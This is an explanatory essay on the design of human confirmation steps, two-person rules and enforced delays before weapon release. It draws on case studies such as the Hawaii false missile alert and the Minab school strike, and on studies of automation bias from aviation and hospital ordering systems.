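# Confirmation steps, two-person rules and enforced delays before weapon release

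## From target nomination to weapon release

A release step is any action or agreement that a military requires after someone has chosen a target and before a weapon can fire or drop. Examples include a drone operator pressing a consent button and a bomber crew getting spoken clearance. These steps take time and effort, which designers often add on purpose to make people stop and think or to prevent them from acting alone. This is called deliberate friction. Unplanned friction, such as a slow satellite link or a commander who is away from the radio, can also delay a strike, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to look at the target again.

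It is hard for an outside observer to tell whether a release step works, because an operator who studies the picture and agrees leaves the same log entry as one who clicks without looking.

### One strike, stage by stage

Suppose a surveillance drone is circling a town during a war, and recognition software running on its video marks a truck beside a low building. This is the finding stage, and an analyst can stop the process with almost no effort by dismissing the mark.

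Next, analysts have to identify the truck, which might carry rockets or drinking water. They compare the video with older images, intercepted radio traffic and reports from people nearby, and they can stop the strike by declining to confirm what the truck is. Their accuracy is very important because the people who act later work mostly from the analysts' file. If that file lists a water tanker as a rocket launcher, even a commander who reads it carefully can approve an attack on the tanker.

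Staff or software then nominate the truck. A nominated target is a person, object or place that has been proposed for attack but not yet approved. Targeting staff can send the nomination back for more evidence or drop it. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that the 2016 version of the US targeting manual included a warning in bold type that careless target development could have "negative strategic repercussions".

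Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* gives the usual account of how a nominated target is approved, in which analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the case and a commander makes the final decision. A lawyer can object, and the commander can refuse or approve with conditions, such as using a smaller bomb or attacking only while the street is empty.

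At the release stage, the crew finds the truck with its own sensors, compares it with the description and fires. Until the crew fires, the pilot, the weapons operator or a commander who is listening in can call off the attack. After that it is usually too late, although crews can steer some guided missiles away in the last seconds of flight.

The last step is assessment, when analysts work out what the weapon hit. This comes too late to stop the strike, but an honest assessment can prevent the next one, which matters if the same software has marked a dozen similar trucks.

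Release steps come late, in the approval and release stages, after other people have made most of the choices that decide whether the strike is a good one. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that a commander who confines an autonomous weapon to one area, one class of target or a few hours may exercise more control than an operator who intervenes at the last minute, and that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists three practical kinds of control: limits on the weapon itself, limits on where forces use it, and interaction between the human and the machine during use. A release step provides only the last kind. If the list of nominated targets is poor, whoever confirms the release has to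 catch every bad target that the earlier stages let through, which is too much to rely on a release step for.

### Planned attacks and targets that appear

The same stages can take months, or a minute or less. US doctrine distinguishes "deliberate targeting" from "dynamic targeting", and the U.S. Air Force's *3-60 Summary of Key Changes* lists them as separate subjects. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about beforehand, such as a bridge or a headquarters. Dynamic targeting covers targets, such as the truck in the example, that turn up during an operation or that staff identify too late to include in the plan.

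Close to the front line, a few people may carry out every stage. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone mission: a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to engage. Hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people, and the paper does not list a lawyer among them.

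In a planned attack, the approval may be days old by the time the aircraft arrives, and a family may have moved into the targeted headquarters since, so the release step has to make the crew check whether the approval still fits what is on the ground. With a target that has just appeared, the release step may be the only review, and there may be hardly any time for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

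### Four families of release step

The simplest safeguard is a consent step, in which the system cannot act until an operator agrees. For example, software shows a vehicle on a screen, and the launcher stays locked until the operator presses "engage".

An enforced delay, or dwell time, is a minimum wait before the system accepts the operator's consent. For example, the "engage" button might stay grey for a fixed number of seconds after the target appears. ARI has proposed five seconds as a legal minimum for most lethal decisions.

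Two-person control is a rule or mechanism that prevents any one person from completing the action. In the best-known case, two officers in a US nuclear missile launch centre have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

Another confirmation step is spoken clearance. A pilot supporting ground troops holds fire until a controller speaks an agreed phrase over the radio. The controller is responsible for knowing where the friendly soldiers are.

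Real procedures combine these measures. A ground controller who gives spoken clearance, for example, is also a second person. A two-key switch physically prevents one officer from launching alone, whereas a pilot waiting for radio clearance can usually release the weapon at any moment and is held back only by training and orders. A specification should therefore state whether a mechanism or a rule enforces each step, because people get round the two in different ways.

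### Waiting for consent, or acting unless stopped

Some systems fire only after a person approves, while others fire unless a person objects. The two can look almost identical on a screen. They differ most when the operator does nothing, which may happen because the operator is distracted or confused, or has lost the data link. In that case, only the system that doesn't require approval fires.

A ten-second countdown can be either an enforced delay or a veto window, and the two are easy to confuse. In an enforced delay, the operator cannot fire until the countdown ends, which protects the target if the operator is unsure. In a veto window, the weapon fires by itself when the countdown ends unless the operator stops it, so hesitating has the same effect as agreeing. A requirement for "a ten-second human review period" would fit either design.

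There are sound reasons to build some systems to fire unless a human vetoes the shot. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds, as ARI notes, which is too fast for anyone to consent. The Aegis system on US warships can pair targets with weapons automatically, while human supervisors can override it. These systems mostly defend against things already in flight, where firing late may get the crew killed, so the argument for them is much weaker when the target is something like a parked truck.

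Writers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop", but these terms are imprecise. DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that "the loop" stands for little more than a decision-making process. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. It is safer to specify what happens if no one acts.

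### Automation bias

Either arrangement depends on a person who is willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, without checking other information. In the truck example, an operator with this bias approves the strike because the software has wrongly labelled the truck a launcher, or assumes there are no civilians nearby because the software gives no warning, when it may be unable to detect them.

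ARI illustrates the problem with an invented naval officer whose console shows a fast attack craft and a confidence score of 94 percent. She has time to read the score but not to ask what the other six percent contains, or whether the radio signal that the software matched to the boat came from it. She authorizes the strike, and the system records a human decision. ARI argues that automation bias grows as the time to decide shrinks. Critics raised a similar worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026, after the reported use of AI targeting software in that year's war with Iran (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

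Fatigue from long watches and mental overload can weaken human review, as can lack of time, according to Just Security's article on embedded judgment. The article also argues that an interface which hides uncertainty or limits the override makes human intervention "more symbolic than substantive". Puscas also warns of under-trust, in which operators discount a system that is right. A useful release step helps operators tell good nominations from bad ones. A high refusal rate does not prove that a step does this, because a step that only makes operators nervous will stop both kinds.

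### What current rules require

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive sets no minimum time for that judgment and no number of approvers. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version did not require a human in the loop either, and that the phrase appeared nowhere in department policy. The previous version relied instead on a demanding senior review of most proposed autonomous weapons. The loose wording has some merit, since a single minimum time or number of approvers could hardly suit both a rocket interceptor and a planned raid on a headquarters.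 But ARI objects that an operator who merely scans a recommendation and authorizes it may satisfy the policy.

The 2023 text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary that he was concerned a rapid revision might cut back testing or commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so anyone writing a specification should check for one before relying on the 2023 text.

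US targeting doctrine is also changing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report on an unpublished new version that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. Under the existing procedure, a human starts each action. Under the new version, AI could start some steps under human supervision. A defense official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

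Allied policies are no more exact. A designer cannot derive a number of seconds from Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" or NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes side by side.

International law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI, CNN reported. In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, decided in Geneva to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. They could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) and *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026)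 both attribute the weak result to opposition from the United States and Russia, among others. The decision leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the treaty's expert group had already replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Questions for a designer

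None of these rules specifies how long an operator should wait or how many people should agree. Whoever designs a release step has to decide both, and the early decisions limit the later ones.

1. Which error must the step stop: a hand on the wrong control, or a false belief about the target?
2. What must a single operator see and do in order to consent?
3. What will keep the operator's attention on the prompt after it has appeared hundreds of times?
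4. Should the system make the operator wait, and for how long?
5. Does the action need two people, and what prevents one of them from doing both parts?
6. Does the second person reach an answer before hearing the first person's?
7. If a controller on the ground clears the attack, what must the controller and the pilot each confirm?
8. Does every target get its own decision, or can one decision cover a list, a class or an area?
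9. What does the delay cost in escaped targets and endangered troops, and does the protection justify it?
10. How will busy crews get round the step, and what would remove their reason for doing so?
11. What test would show that the step catches bad strikes?

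## Deciding which error a release step must stop

A bad strike can happen because an operator presses the wrong button, misreads a video, relies on an outdated database entry or ignores orders. A release step that stops one of these errors may do nothing about the others, so a designer has to decide which error to stop before choosing the step.

A slip is an action the person did not intend, such as tapping target 41 when the order was for target 14. A mistake is an intended action based on a false belief, as when a crew aims at and destroys a water tanker it believes is a rocket launcher. Operators will usually admit a slip when they see what happened, but will defend a mistake until someone gives them new information.

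Relying on outdated data is also a mistake, but it needs separate treatment because the belief was once true. Analysts may have correctly identified a barracks that later became a clinic. Reading the file more carefully won't reveal the change and may make a reviewer more confident.

An unauthorised act is a deliberate release by someone without the authority to order it or carry it out. That person may have no false beliefs.

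| Failure | Release steps that can stop it | Why the other steps fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: the operator taps the wrong target number | A consent prompt that shows which target the operator has selected; a short enforced delay, if the selection stays on screen; a second person who compares the selection with the order | Spoken clearance covers the target that everyone intended, so it does not catch a wrong entry unless someone reads the entry back |
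| Mistake about what the target is: the crew takes a tanker for a launcher | A second person who examines the evidence separately; a ground controller who can see the vehicle | The operator believes the target is right and answers "yes" to a prompt; a delay adds no evidence unless the operator uses it to look again |
| Reliance on outdated data: the barracks is now a clinic | A lock that holds the weapon until someone has compared the file with recent images; a crew or controller who can see the site as it is now | A prompt, a delay and a second signature all fail if everyone works from the same old file |
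| Unauthorised act: the operator attacks without orders | Two-person control that a lock or code enforces | The operator will answer the prompt, wait out the delay and ignore any rule that requires clearance |

A second person appears in every row, but what that person needs depends on the error. They need to see the command to catch a slip, the evidence to catch a misidentification, and information newer than the file to catch outdated data. To stop an unauthorised act, they may need only to hold the other key and refuse to turn it. A specification that just requires "a second approver" doesn't state what that person must be able to see or do.

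### The false missile alert in Hawaii

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert by phone, television and radio, warning the whole state that a ballistic missile was on its way. Officials first said that an employee had pressed the wrong button on a drop-down menu (DW, *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, 2018), which would have been a slip.

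The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, gave a different account in its preliminary findings, which Wiley (2018) presented in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. The night supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill at the shift change, and phoned the day shift pretending to be US Pacific Command. The supervisor then played a recording that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included "this is not a drill", a line from the script for a real attack. Three officers heard it on a speakerphone.

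The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". Believing the threat was real, the officer chose the template for a live alert. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and the officer clicked "yes".

The prompt could not stop an officer who thought a missile was minutes away, because that officer would already be sure. It was also a poor defence against slips. Wiley reported that its wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and that it gave the officer no further chance to review the message. A prompt reading "You are about to send a LIVE alert to the entire state" might well have stopped someone who had meant to choose the test template, but someone who believed a missile was coming would still have clicked "yes".

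There is some doubt about what the officer believed. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, which had to rely on a written statement that the agency passed on, and Wiley said the FCC could not fully judge whether the statement was true. Some support for it comes from the officer correctly remembering the words "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the drill script.

A second officer could have caught either error. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told a US Senate committee on the FCC's behalf that a second sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one officer thought the event was real. That reasoning depends on the other officers having heard the word "exercise" in the recording. If the supervisor had left it out, they might all have believed the missile was real, and a second officer might have signed off as easily as the first.

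The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced on the day of the alert that it had already introduced a two-person rule for tests and real warnings. Wiley described a requirement for two officers to sign in with their own credentials and validate every transmission. Accounts of the earlier practice differ slightly. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018), the FCC found that the agency had not required a second officer's confirmation before that morning. Hara (2018), in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, a review for the state governor, found that not all shifts had required two people, which suggests that some did.

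Hara's team also noted that the alert software had no feature for two people to log in and approve a message, and recommended adding one. Without that feature, the new rule could stop an honestly mistaken officer, who would turn to a colleague as required, but not one determined to send the alert alone.

The second sign-off would have taken little time, since the other officers were in the same room. Speed mattered because residents would have less than 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and a missile's impact, according to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

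A person with a false belief will confirm a strike as readily as the officer in Hawaii confirmed an alert. Adding a second approver is a weaker remedy for strikes, because that person may see only the file that misled the first, whereas the other officers in Hawaii had heard the evidence for themselves. Officials in Hawaii could also correct the false alert, although it took them 38 minutes. A completed strike cannot be undone.

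### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The attack killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible for the strike on the school in Minab, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the error. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays the newspaper's account that US Central Command fired on coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database. The database still listed the school as part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about a decade.

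The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, O'Connor reported. It had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who members of Congress say submitted a first version in April, according to Egypt Independent (2026). The fullest account of the conclusions is a Bloomberg report from October. According to a summary of that report by Crust News, an outlet sharply critical of the administration, the inquiry found that the strike rested on flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and an overreliance on AI. President Trump has not consistently accepted even the finding that the US was responsible. In late June he said "I don't think it was us" and admitted he had not read the report, according to the Associated Press (2026).

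Although the report is secret, the evidence that the data was out of date is fairly strong. The preliminary finding in March and the October account of the finished report agree on this point. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. Crust News reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission called the school "clearly identifiable" and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The US State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

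The software's role is much less clear. US forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Semafor says can cut planning from hours or days to minutes. The campaign hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In March, Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. But Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI, and Crootof (2026) held the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*.

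"Overreliance on AI" could mean that software proposed the school as a target, that planners trusted a list because software had produced it, or that the pace of the campaign left nobody time to check. Each would require a different remedy, and the leaked summary does not specify which is meant. No public finding establishes that the software misidentified the school. It could have worked as designed and still passed on a false entry from the database.

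### An error that the screen does not display

The Pentagon hasn't disclosed what the person who approved the Minab strike saw. If the screen showed the coordinates, a label reading "Revolutionary Guard compound" and an image from before the wall went up, all three would have matched, because they dated from a time when the label was true. Answering a prompt, waiting 30 seconds and asking a colleague to read the same screen would not have changed the approver's decision. Semafor makes a similar point about the analysts, whose outdated material would have given them no reason to question the military label unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

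Someone in the system may have known the site was a school. The military missed a note saying so, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. O'Connor also cites media reports of ignored warnings. If the note was in a record that the approver never opened, more care at the final prompt would not have revealed it. If the note was on the screen and the approver skipped it, a better display or more time might have helped. The public evidence does not settle which happened, and this is what designers most need to learn from the investigation's full report.

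A release step meant to catch outdated data has to bring in information from outside the target's file. Analysts can compare a new image with the old one before the system unlocks the weapon. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would check targets against public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a human to review. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could label a headquarters as a school, so a mismatch should send the target back to an analyst rather than cancel the strike automatically.

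An easier measure is to show the approver how old the evidence is, using the date of the newest image or report that someone has examined. If the screen shows only when a clerk last edited the record, copying a ten-year-old entry into a new database could make it look current.

### How many errors a prompt leaves behind

An invented example shows how much the choice of error matters. Suppose staff and software nominate 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong. Five of the errors are slips, such as a mistyped coordinate, ten come from outdated data, and five are misidentifications. A consent prompt catches 80 percent of the slips, because operators notice the wrong entry when they see it again, but only 10 percent of the other errors.

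| Error | Wrong nominations | Prompt catches | Stopped | Left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slip | 5 | 80% | 4 | 1 |
| Outdated data | 10 | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| Misidentified target | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 20 | | 5.5 | 14.5 |

Fractional targets are averages over many such lists. The prompt stops a little over a quarter of the errors, and improving it would hardly help, because even a prompt that caught every slip would leave 13.5 wrong targets. If the designer instead keeps the original prompt and adds a comparison with recent images that catches 70 percent of the remaining outdated entries, the comparison stops another 6.3 errors and leaves 8.2.

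The result also depends on the mix of errors. If 15 of the 20 had been slips and five false beliefs, the original prompt would have stopped 12.5. A supplier could therefore test a prompt on mistyped coordinates, truthfully report that it catches 80 percent of errors, and sell it to a force whose errors are mostly of another kind.

No public figures show how common each error is, but false beliefs seem to matter a great deal. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Crootof recalls a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after US forces misidentified their targets. Well-known cases are a poor sample, since slips that harm no one rarely make the news. A military can get better numbers by investigating its own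 bad strikes and near misses and recording which error caused each one. Lewis warned that militaries that don't assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot tell whether their tools are making things better or worse.

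## Designing a consent step for one operator

Military aircraft had consent steps long before anyone wrote targeting software. Engineers built them from switches and wiring, mainly to keep a weapon from leaving the aircraft by accident. A consent button on a targeting screen has to meet a harder requirement, because the person who presses it should also have judged whether the strike is right.

### Switches, guards and release consent

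To drop a bomb, a pilot usually has to at least turn on the master arm switch, which enables the weapon-release circuits, and then press a release button on the control stick. With the master arm switch off, the button should do nothing. Designers often put critical switches under a hinged cover, called a guard, so that a sleeve or a stray hand can't move them.

MIL-STD-1760, the US standard for the electrical connection between aircraft and weapon, adds a further barrier, a signal called release consent. The aircraft's computer sends commands such as "launch" over a shared data cable, while a separate wire carries the consent signal. The weapon should obey a safety-critical command only while that wire is live, so a software fault that sends a stray launch command can't fire the weapon by itself. Despite its name, the signal shows only that the aircraft has enabled the release, not what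 the pilot looked at or understood.

Bomb racks have a similar lock. Under *MIL-STD-2088B*, the US standard for bomb racks, the safety interlock normally arms only after two separate and distinct events, although an alternative clause allows one. The interlock must also be able to return to safe when the intent to release ends or the rack loses power. The two-event clause does not specify operator actions, so a designer who wants two deliberate human acts has to add that requirement.

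NASA requires space systems to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, and designers must verify this with an analysis of human error. The obvious way to comply is to require two distinct actions for anything hazardous, as weapon designers commonly do. This protection does little good if crews can easily switch it off, and the US Defense Department's *Software System Safety Engineering Handbook* requires that nobody be able to activate an override by accident or without authorisation.

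A second action adds much protection only if errors on the two actions are independent. Suppose an operator presses the wrong control once in 1,000 attempts. If a second control has the same error rate and the errors are independent, the operator will make both errors about once in a million attempts. But if crews have practised "arm, fire" until it is a single motion, the second press might follow a wrong first press half the time, which raises the rate to one in 2,000. The two controls should therefore require different movements, and the screen should show the selected target between the two actions.

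All of this mainly stops slips. A pilot who has mistaken a tanker for a launcher will work every switch on purpose.

### What pilots miss when they consent

Aviation researchers call the use of consent steps "management by consent". In a survey, 206 airline pilots strongly preferred it to systems that act unless stopped, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards systems that act unless stopped when time was short, the workload was high or the task mattered less.

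In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether consent gives pilots the control they expect. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have rejected or corrected.

The conflicts were of the two types defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, as when a pilot is told to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or acts in an undesirable way.

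The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, describes how a 757's flight computer deletes the altitude limits stored for the descent when the pilot enters a new landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction. But if the controller has only moved it to a parallel runway, the old limits still apply, and pilots often don't notice that they are gone. Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits tend to check the displays that would confirm what they expect, so they are unlikely to check for a deletion they didn't request.

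In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25 percent of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers. Automation that loaded instructions without any typing also left pilots less aware of their own altitude, so they were less likely to catch an impossible "descent". When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly.

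Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect the faulty behaviour, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet gained enough experience to make up for it. Olson (1999) found in a doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. Telling operators to distrust the software may therefore not make them better at finding its errors.

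This is good evidence that consent can be uninformed, since the pilots were professionals in a type of aircraft they knew. It may overstate how well a consent step works, because every descent contained a problem, whereas an operator who has approved 50 sound targets has less reason to expect a bad one. In a strike, an operator might agree to fire one missile at a truck without knowing that the software has also assigned a second missile, or will switch to another truck if the first drives away. A consent screen should state everything the system will do once the operator agrees, and highlight anything the operator did not request.

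### Giving up a correct answer

The pilots failed to see problems, but an operator can also see the target correctly and then defer to a machine that is wrong. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied this with a simulated drone mission in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say, with no time limit, whether it had shown enemies or civilians.

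A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its answers were random. It disagreed half the time.

| Result | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
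| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that followed the robot against the first answer | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Most of the participants' first answers were right, so the robot's objections were usually wrong, but participants accepted most of them. The robot's random agreement also did harm by making participants about 16 percentage points more confident. In the online experiment, participants reversed 65.1 percent of their answers when a machine disagreed through a text box and 67.9 percent when a friendly, talking humanoid did, so making the interface less lifelike wouldn't solve the problem.

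The percentages should not be applied to drone crews. The participants were university volunteers and people recruited online, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real target identification. It tested memory of a brief flash, and participants never learned during the task whether the robot had been right. Deferring was also fairly sensible, because participants in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and if it had been right 95 percent of the time, following it would have saved lives. The experiment shows how readily uncertain people defer to a machine when they can't check its record, and an operator who sees a confidence score but no history of past errors can't check it either.

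By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a more recent field study (November 2025) on ethical decisions in the military, found that participants who received a robot's advice often questioned its moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But people may well reject a machine's moral advice and still believe its label for a truck. Holbrook and colleagues also counted what people did, whereas the 2025 finding relies on participants' own explanations, and few people would describe themselves as following anything blindly.

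As one remedy, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation. But their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. An operator facing an ordinary consent prompt has even less protection, because the software's label is the first thing on the screen. Asking for the operator's answer first is still worthwhile because it records any disagreement. The system can then respond, for example by holding the weapon and sending the target back to an analyst, instead of asking the operator to reconsider alone.

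### One click or a few seconds of typing

Hospitals have tested consent steps on a much larger scale. A doctor ordering drugs on a computer can easily open the wrong patient's record, much as an operator can tap target 41 instead of 14. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other staff to one of three versions of the ordering software and followed 901,776 ordering sessions.

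One group of staff used the ordinary software. The second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when the order screen opened, and had to click once to confirm them. The third group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. Compared with the ordinary software, the click cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent and re-entry cut them by about 40 percent. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 28 percent for the click and from 29 to 50 percent for re-entry.

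The researchers counted the errors with a measure called retract-and-reorder. According to *Our Impact*, a Columbia University page on Adelman's research, a computer searches for orders that someone cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. When researchers telephoned staff soon after such events, 170 of 223 (76 percent) proved to be wrong-patient orders. The search found more than 5,000 in one year, whereas earlier voluntary reporting had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital.

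The measure is seriously limited because it counts only errors that the person notices and corrects within minutes. If a doctor orders for the wrong patient and never realises, the error isn't counted. In principle, a safeguard could even lower the count by making people so overconfident that they stop catching their own errors. Nothing suggests that this happened in the trial, but the measure couldn't have ruled it out.

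Re-entry also takes longer than a click. Columbia University reports 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. A rough comparison assumes that every order needs its own check, that a click takes one second and that re-entry takes five, so re-entry adds four seconds per order.

| Check | Wrong orders left per 100,000 | Staff time per 100,000 orders | Time per error prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58 | 0 | n/a |
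| One click | 49 | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| Re-entry | 35 | 139 hours | 6 hours |

A hospital might reasonably hesitate to spend six hours of typing on each error caught, when staff would have caught most of those errors anyway. A military has much less reason to hesitate. At five seconds per target, re-entry for the roughly 13,000 targets of the US campaign against Iran would have taken operators only about 18 hours in total. The total workload is therefore a weak objection to re-entry in a planned strike, although five seconds can matter a great deal when a target is about to fire.

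The trial supports re-entry as a defence against slips. The doctors knew which patient they meant to treat, and the check helped them notice that they had opened a different record. The trial offers no evidence that typing a target's details would reveal that a truck had been misidentified. It also does not show how much of the benefit came from recalling the patient and how much from slowing down.

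### A picture instead of a prompt

Some hospitals have reduced the same error without asking the doctor to do anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, examined about 2.56 million orders in a Boston emergency department. Retract-and-reorder events occurred in 133 of every 100,000 orders when the record showed the patient's photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of an error were 43 percent lower with a photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar difference, 40 percent, in a children's hospital system.

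Photographs may work as well as re-entry, but the evidence for them is weaker. The Boston hospital did not assign them at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. That probably hid some of the benefit, because staff made fewer of these errors with very sick patients, but there may be other differences that nobody measured. Photographs also shift work to registration staff, who have to take them. The hospital spent less than $1,600 on equipment.

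*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised US national guide that nevertheless strongly recommends photographs. The revision also dropped earlier advice to let doctors open only one patient's record at a time. A randomised trial and several other studies found that this restriction did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and some staff got round it. A designer shouldn't assume that a step is protective because it is inconvenient.

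Distinctive names can also help prevent mix-ups. A neonatal unit stopped listing newborns under names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson" and began using the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, according to Columbia University, although this was a before-and-after comparison. Operators could similarly confuse targets numbered 14 and 41, while "truck, north bridge" and "radar, airfield" would be harder to mix up.

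Pictures will probably help less with targets than with patients. People are good at recognising familiar faces, and the doctor has often met the patient, but one flat roof or grey truck looks much like another from above. A stored picture can also make an outdated file more convincing, as with the barracks that became a clinic, so the screen should show the current sensor image beside the stored one, with the date of each.

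### What to put on the screen

The pilots' trouble with crowded pages suggests keeping the consent screen short. For the truck beside the low building, it could show the live image, the dated file image, a plain name, the weapon and anything the system will do afterwards. Olson recommends drawing attention to important changes with colour, brightness or sound, and using a diagram where the operator would otherwise have to combine several numbers. A misplaced coordinate is much easier to see on a map with the aim point marked than in a row of digits. If the important fact is on another page, the operator has to suspect a problem before looking for it.

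The operator should re-enter information from a source other than the selected record. If the screen shows "target 41" and the operator has to type "41", the check will pass even when the order was for 14. Having the operator type the number from the written order, with the selected number hidden, would expose the mistake. To test the operator's view of the target, the system could hide the software's label and have the operator identify what the live image shows. If the operator answers "tanker" and the file lists "launcher", the system has a reason to stop. Operators may start to enter the same few keystrokes automatically, so the designer also has to plan for habit.

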